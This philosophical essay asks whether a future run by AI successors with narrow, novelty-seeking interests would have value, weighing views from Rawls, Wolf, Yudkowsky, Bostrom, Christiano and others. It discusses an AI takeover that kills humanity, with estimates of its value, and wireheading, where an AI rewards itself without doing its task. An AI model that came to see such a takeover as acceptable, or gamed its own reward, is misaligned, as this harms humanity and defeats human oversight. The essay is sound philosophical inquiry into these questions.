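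By the same reasoning, static is good for the noise-watcher and encrypted zeros are good for the puzzle-builder. But Rawls is describing only what is good for the man, given that he exists and can't change. He doesn't claim that a world with more grass-counters would be better, or that parents who could choose their child's nature should choose a grass-counter's. People deciding what kind of AI to build are in the position of those parents. A successor could also probably edit its own tastes, so Rawls's condition that nobody can change the man might not hold for it.

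The Aristotelian Principle seems to give the hopeful argument more support. Rawls supposes that activities form chains, each using all the skills of the one before it and some others, and that people tend to move up these chains, stopping largely because they run out of time and energy. Hardly anyone makes an elaborate ritual of tying a tie, but a prisoner with little else to do might. A successor with billions of years could go up every chain, and even counting grass might become intricate. But Rawls presents the principle as a fact about humans and some animals, one that natural selection may explain, so it needn't be true of an AI. The puzzle-builder's measure doesn't reward skill, so even if the puzzle-builder became the greatest mathematician in history, encrypted zeros would still give it the highest score.

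The American philosopher Richard Taylor went further in *Good and Evil* (1970). In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. In one of Taylor's versions, the stones stay at the top, and Sisyphus builds them into a beautiful, lasting temple. In the other, the gods put something in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. His labor is as pointless as before, but he now gets what he wants for eternity. Taylor thinks the temple helps less than one would expect, because once it was finished Sisyphus would have nothing left to do except look at it. He concludes that the meaning of a life comes from the will of the person living it. He adds that, from a distance, human life looks much like Sisyphus's, except that people's children take over the work.

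On Taylor's view, all three successors lead meaningful lives, and pitying them would be a mistake. Most readers find this hard to accept about Sisyphus, and they usually respond that the gods have tricked him a second time.

Peer, who has carved 162,329 table legs in Egan's *Permutation City*, uses a program called an exoself to give himself a new passion at random intervals. Before woodwork he contributed new results to group theory, and before that he wrote more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky calls the passage horrifying. Peer learned nothing from the last table leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky argues that if Peer is willing to adjust what pleases him, he might as well enjoy tic-tac-toe or lie on a pillow in permanent ecstasy. He says that carving table legs isn't "a worthy use of a human-level intelligence",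 and that a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time.

The complaint that Peer's pleasure is artificial seems weak, because nobody chooses what to find fascinating. Evolution gave people their taste for gossip and sunsets. The complaint that he learns nothing is stronger. It counts heavily against the noise-watcher, which has nothing to learn, and against the puzzle-builder, since finding one random key doesn't help it find the next. The theorem-lister escapes this complaint because it learns a new fact with every line, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who wants insights that make later problems easier.

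Some of his readers defended Peer. One suggested that something might go wrong with leg 89,402, such as an unknown creature crawling out of the wood, and force Peer to rethink everything he knew about table legs. Another asked for respect for the pleasure of doing things, whether or not they are educational. A third pointed out that the exoself picks his passions at random, so the table legs came after the operas by chance. This makes Peer's life as a whole more varied than almost any human life. A successor that spent a thousand years on static between operas would be much easier to accept than one that spent forever on static.

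### Whether the object deserves the interest

Susan Wolf, another American philosopher, agrees with Taylor that fulfillment matters but denies that it is enough for a meaningful life. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to love something worth loving and be able to do something with it or for it. The lives she thinks fall short include those of a woman who lives for her pet goldfish and a man who copies out *War and Peace* by hand. She suspects the drug given to Taylor's happy Sisyphus either makes him see something in stone-rolling that isn't there or dulls his mind until he stops noticing how empty it is.

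Wolf treats meaning as separate from happiness and morality, so she can grant that the noise-watcher is blissful and harms nobody and still say that its existence is meaningless. The same goes for the puzzle-builder. The theorem-lister is a more interesting case, because mathematics is worth loving and its list contains Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. But it values each line for being new to the list, so it loves Euclid's theorem no more than "1 = 1 or 17 is an even number", and its love isn't a response to what is good about mathematics.

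Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory theory of what makes something worth loving. Without one, her view depends on judgments about particular cases, and so far only humans have made those judgments.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology had solved every practical problem. He distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. Advanced technology could abolish the feeling, leaving someone fascinated by a blank wall for a thousand years, but the worry would remain that the wall doesn't deserve that fascination.

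He doesn't conclude that a life must be highly interesting to be good. If it must, people already have a problem, because the supply of great discoveries is limited and each, like evolution by natural selection, can be made for the first time only once. The same problem arises within a single life. A baby learns that lasting objects and other people exist, and hardly any adult learns something that important again. If the value of a life depended mainly on how interesting its discoveries were, most people's best years would be in infancy.

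This weakens the converse, at least for lives that contain other good things. Friendship, comfort and pleasure don't need to be interesting to be worth having. The point hardly applies to the three successors, since fascination is all they have.

### The charge of parochialism

A defender of the successor can reply that humans aren't qualified to make these judgments. A six-year-old would say that algebra is just marks on paper and not worth a lifetime's attention. She couldn't correct this mistake by thinking harder, because she lacks the ideas she would need to see what she was missing. Humans may be in the same position relative to a mind a million times more capable than theirs. An activity that looks to them like endlessly shuffling chess pieces could be as worthwhile to that mind as a late Beethoven quartet is to a musician.

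The defender can appeal to a principle from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we rank two pleasures by asking people who know both. A pig may think its life is better than that of Socrates, but it knows only its own side of the question. A successor trained on everything humans ever wrote would know a good deal about human pleasures as well as its own, while humans would know only theirs. By Mill's test the successor is the competent judge, and humans who call its interests boring are, like the pig, judging without knowing both sides.

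History also appears to support the charge. Pressman, who expects AI successors to get bored roughly as people do, points out that people from 1500 would find modern society strange and offensive. Few people today think this makes the modern world less valuable. By the same reasoning, the judgment of people in 2026 shouldn't settle how valuable the next billion years would be.

The charge shows that human boredom is poor evidence about things humans can't follow. But people can follow static, and a more capable mind would find nothing more in it. Encrypted zeros are almost as simple. The charge is much stronger for chess endings, or for a theorem whose proof nobody could read in a lifetime, because people might be missing something there.

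Failing to understand something also isn't a reason to think it is good. If the child can't judge a page of algebra, she can't judge a page of nonsense made to look like algebra either. We should be uncertain about the value of a future we can't understand, and how hopeful we should be depends on how the successor acquired its interests.

Mill's test also favors the successor less clearly than it first seems to. He wanted judges who knew both pleasures and were equally capable of enjoying them. The noise-watcher could know every human poem by heart and be unable to enjoy one, because it values only surprise. Like Mill's pig, it isn't qualified to compare the two. A competent judge would have to be a third mind, able to enjoy both kinds of life, and we can't assume that it would prefer watching noise.

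In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a critic who says that a galaxy of agents nothing like humans, absorbed in their own goals, would be fine, and that only a bigot would object. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome such a galaxy, even if its people looked nothing like him, pursued pleasures he couldn't empathize with, traded unimaginable goods and lived lives he could never understand. But he argues that arbitrary goals wouldn't produce it. A civilization of strange people with friends, markets and life stories already has a great deal in common with humans, and an agent with an arbitrary goal would be far more likely to make paperclips. Wanting strange minds to flourish is itself a human value, and a successor without it wouldn't want the same for humans.

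According to Pressman, Yudkowsky has since summarized a good future in an interview as one with "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". Pressman thinks this description rules out the futures people dread without tying the successor to human habits. He also thinks many people who seem to disagree about the future want roughly this, including those who talk about spreading intelligence or the light of consciousness.

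The noise-watcher and the puzzle-builder could pass two parts of the test, since both might be conscious and enjoying themselves. They would have trouble with the part about caring for each other, first because a single mind has no one else to care for. Pressman considers it 90% likely that there would be more than one AI successor, because communication delays between stars would force even a single mind to split. He argues that successors who wanted fun would want to have it together, and that keeping others willing to play requires some fairness, which would look to us like care.

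His argument works well for games that need several players. Encrypted zeros need only one player, and a second puzzle-builder would mainly compete for the matter used to build devices. Theorem-listers could divide up the work and share their lists, but that is a reason to value colleagues for what they produce, whereas someone who cares about a friend keeps caring after the friend stops being useful.

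Pressman also gives a reason to think that the puzzle-builder would never exist. Making puzzles for itself resembles what AI researchers call *wireheading*, in which an agent gets its reward directly without doing what the reward was for. He thinks designers will run into this cheating early, in small ways, and won't be able to build AIs that carry out long plans until they have trained it out. He compares these AIs to most people, who avoid heroin because they have learned to fear the pleasure it offers. He puts the chance that a general-purpose AI would avoid wireheading at about 80%. He may be right about cheating on tasks that somebody else set. But if the successor values compression progress itself, making puzzles isn't cheating by its own standards, and it has no reason to fear making them.

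### A successor that feels nothing

Most of these arguments assume that the successor feels something when it is absorbed in its work, but the novelty measures don't require any feeling. OpenAI's researchers trained agents to seek surprise in *Super Mario Bros.* by giving them a numerical reward, and the experiment would make just as much sense if the agents enjoyed none of it. A successor could tirelessly seek new things for their own sake, as in step 1, and have no experiences at all.

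In *Value Is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes this possibility as an agent with every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He isn't sure that such an agent is possible, but he thinks a universe without witnesses might as well not exist. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly describes a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, which he calls "a Disneyland without children".

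The English philosopher G. E. Moore once defended the opposite view. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to compare the most beautiful world they could imagine with a heap of filth, assuming nobody would ever see either. He thought it was better that the beautiful world should exist. In *Ethics* (1912), he seemed to give this up and suggested that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling.

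Even on Moore's earlier view, the three successors would produce little of value. Static and encrypted zeros aren't beautiful. Mathematical truths may be beautiful, but they hold whether or not a machine prints them, so printing them adds little. An unfeeling successor that composed music or laid out gardens across a galaxy would create more value, if beauty can matter with nobody to see it.

An unfeeling successor's work could also be valuable to others. If some humans survived, or aliens found its archives a million years later, a good library would be worth having. Its value would depend on whether readers found anything in it, and a library of keys would be no use to anyone. The converse comes closest to being right here, because when the successor itself gets nothing out of its discoveries, interesting some other mind is nearly the only way they can matter.

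Pressman tentatively puts the chance that AI successors would be conscious at about 80%. He thinks the chance is lower for systems that mostly search through possible actions, as chess programs do, than for systems that rely on networks trained on human writing. If he is right, a successor's design matters as much as its curiosity in judging whether its interests are valuable.

Feeling can make a future worse as well as better. Pain presumably evolved because it steers behavior effectively, and a successor indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain for the same reason. A galaxy of puzzle devices would be worse than an empty galaxy if such workers had to maintain the devices.

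### Guesses at what such a future is worth

Pressman considers a fairly favorable kind of AI takeover, in which AIs kill humanity and colonize the universe but are close to humans in temperament, keep learning, and started from models trained on human culture. He calls this an atrocity and a betrayal, but still thinks the result would be worth a substantial fraction of what humans could have achieved. For the sake of argument, and leaning toward his own species, he puts that fraction at 70%.

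He uses the figure to compare a 30-year pause in AI development, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilization, to building AI, with a 10% chance of the murderous successor. If only the long-run future counts, the pause keeps 85% of the possible value. Building AI keeps 97%, including 7% from the successor.

Building AI would still come out ahead, by 90 to 85, if the successor were worth nothing, so the 70% doesn't decide the matter. The answer changes only if the successor's future counts as minus 50% or less. Pressman says he would choose the pause if the other option risked a paperclip-maker, so he must care about something besides the total, perhaps the people who would survive a nuclear war. The comparison also leaves out the danger from any AI that people build after the pause.

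In a 2018 post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave conditions under which an AI that doesn't share human goals would be morally valuable. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Optimists picture automated children making some strange equivalent of art across the universe, but he thinks it is as easy to picture an automated PepsiCo maximizing some strange equivalent of profit. He doesn't rule out that the PepsiCo future would be valuable, but he doesn't think it's obvious.

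His example of a successor he might welcome is a civilization that evolved inside a detailed simulation of Earth. Humans would watch it develop and hand over control only if it seemed decent. One sign of decency would be its willingness to do the same for a simulated civilization of its own. The idea draws on the golden rule, since humans would want to be treated that way if they were in the simulation.

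In the discussion that followed, Christiano said that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. If you aren't glad for it to get what it wants, he argued, you probably won't be glad about the side effects either, because nobody is trying to make those good. By this standard, the noise-watcher fails even if it is conscious, and so does the puzzle-builder. A few mathematicians might sympathize with the theorem-lister, though most of them would be hoping for the good theorems rather than the list.

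*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this pessimism. It suggests that people assign such futures almost no value because they picture a paperclip maximizer, or assume that an AI's preferences will be more or less random unless someone makes extraordinary efforts to align them. But an AI with random-looking preferences could still be conscious. For a utilitarian, who counts the welfare of every mind equally, a universe full of satisfied AIs could be worth a great deal, whatever satisfied them. This view is the most favorable to all three successors, provided that they feel satisfaction and that there are many of them. A single successor watching noise on a galaxy of screens would add only one satisfied mind. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an analysis, written partly with language models, of Christiano's post,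 asks whether an unaligned AI could be valuable by its own lights "and even by our lights". Christiano's standard is stricter than the utilitarian's because it also requires that humans could be glad of what satisfied the successor.

Other guesses vary widely. In an online debate about handing the universe to AIs, one participant thought a misaligned AI might capture 10 to 30% of the possible value. Another guessed 15% for an AI built tomorrow, compared with 100% for one that shared human goals. Both were guessing about AIs in general. Others in similar discussions think the expected value could be negative because of the suffering such AIs might cause.

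These percentages also depend on what counts as 100%. *Better Futures*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but its future if it survives is only 10% as good as it could be. On those numbers, guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best possible value, and ensuring that a surviving civilization flourished would add 72%. The figures aren't about curious successors, but if they were roughly right, a successor worth 10% of the best possible future would be no worse than what humans would manage on their own, while one worth 10% of an ordinary human future would be worth only 1% of the best.

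### When one value is missing

Yudkowsky's side expects the successor's future to be worth far less than 70%, because human values are complex. *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. The list includes "adventure and novelty", but also pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, a just distribution of goods, and a good reputation.

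The hopeful argument assumes that pursuing novelty would also bring about most of the other items on the list. Arbital uses happiness and freedom to explain why that is unlikely. Giving a person slightly more freedom may make her slightly happier, so a weak agent that cared only about happiness might promote freedom. A powerful one would look for better means and end up making huge numbers of brains set to maximum happiness. Similarly, a curious mind with little power might keep friends because they tell it new things, but one with the resources of a galaxy could find richer sources of novelty.

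Arbital cites Schmidhuber's attempt to derive all human values from compression as a cautionary example, and argues that such attempts should be expected to fail because most 1,000-byte strings can't be compressed much. That argument is weaker than it looks, because human values came from evolution, a process with fairly simple rules, and weren't chosen at random. Arbital allows that a short program might in principle pick out human values by rerunning evolutionary histories, although this would take a vast amount of computing and create enormous numbers of suffering minds.

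The most important claim for a successor is that value is *fragile*. Suppose a full description of a worthwhile future takes 1,000 bytes and an AI has 950 of them. Arbital says the AI might achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%. The missing bytes could be the ones specifying that somebody conscious has to live the good life.

How much is lost when one value is missing depends on how values combine. If they add, losing one of twenty equal values removes 5% of the total, but if they multiply, a single zero makes the whole product zero. Consciousness does seem to work like a multiplier, since love or pleasure that nobody feels is hardly love or pleasure. A good reputation seems more like one value added to many others. Yudkowsky says only that a few values work like multipliers, such as boredom, sympathy and consciousness.

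On this reading, 70% and 0% can both be reasonable, because they apply to different successors. Pressman's has learned from human culture, gets bored and probably has companions, so it has kept most of the multipliers. The noise-watcher seeks something like novelty, but it has no sympathy, and its idea of what counts as new is useless to anyone else. The puzzle-builder does no better. The theorem-lister adds knowledge to its score, but the total is still zero because one of its multipliers is zero.

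If values multiply as well as add, a successor's curiosity is valuable only alongside the other values. The 1,000-byte figure may also be too pessimistic in practice, because an AI trained on human writing starts with an approximate copy of all human values, rather than starting from nothing and missing some at random. Small errors in that copy might do little harm, unless the successor pursues a value so hard that it ends up with whatever the errors happened to favor, like someone whose wish is granted too literally.

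Having every human value wouldn't guarantee a rich future either. In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, illustrated this with an imaginary alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. While he can't do this, he lives much like anybody else. Once he passes his values to a superintelligence, it fills the universe with this matter, leaving the universe simple.

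Dai suspects that humans may have a milder form of the same problem. People can have close friends or a good reputation without a galaxy's resources. If most human values are this easy to satisfy, the few that more resources can always satisfy further will shape nearly everything beyond the first few planets. He adds that simple values can still lead to complex outcomes. One reader of the post argued that an agent that wanted only pleasure-filled matter would need enormously complex technology to get it. Another replied that people care instead about the complexity of conscious minds and their societies.

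So a galaxy that looked monotonous to a visitor might still reflect human values. People might have chosen it after long reflection, if pleasure turned out to be the value they kept wanting more of. Someone who thought pleasure was the only good would not object to a galaxy of blissful noise-watchers, except perhaps because the matter in the screens could have been used to make more watchers.
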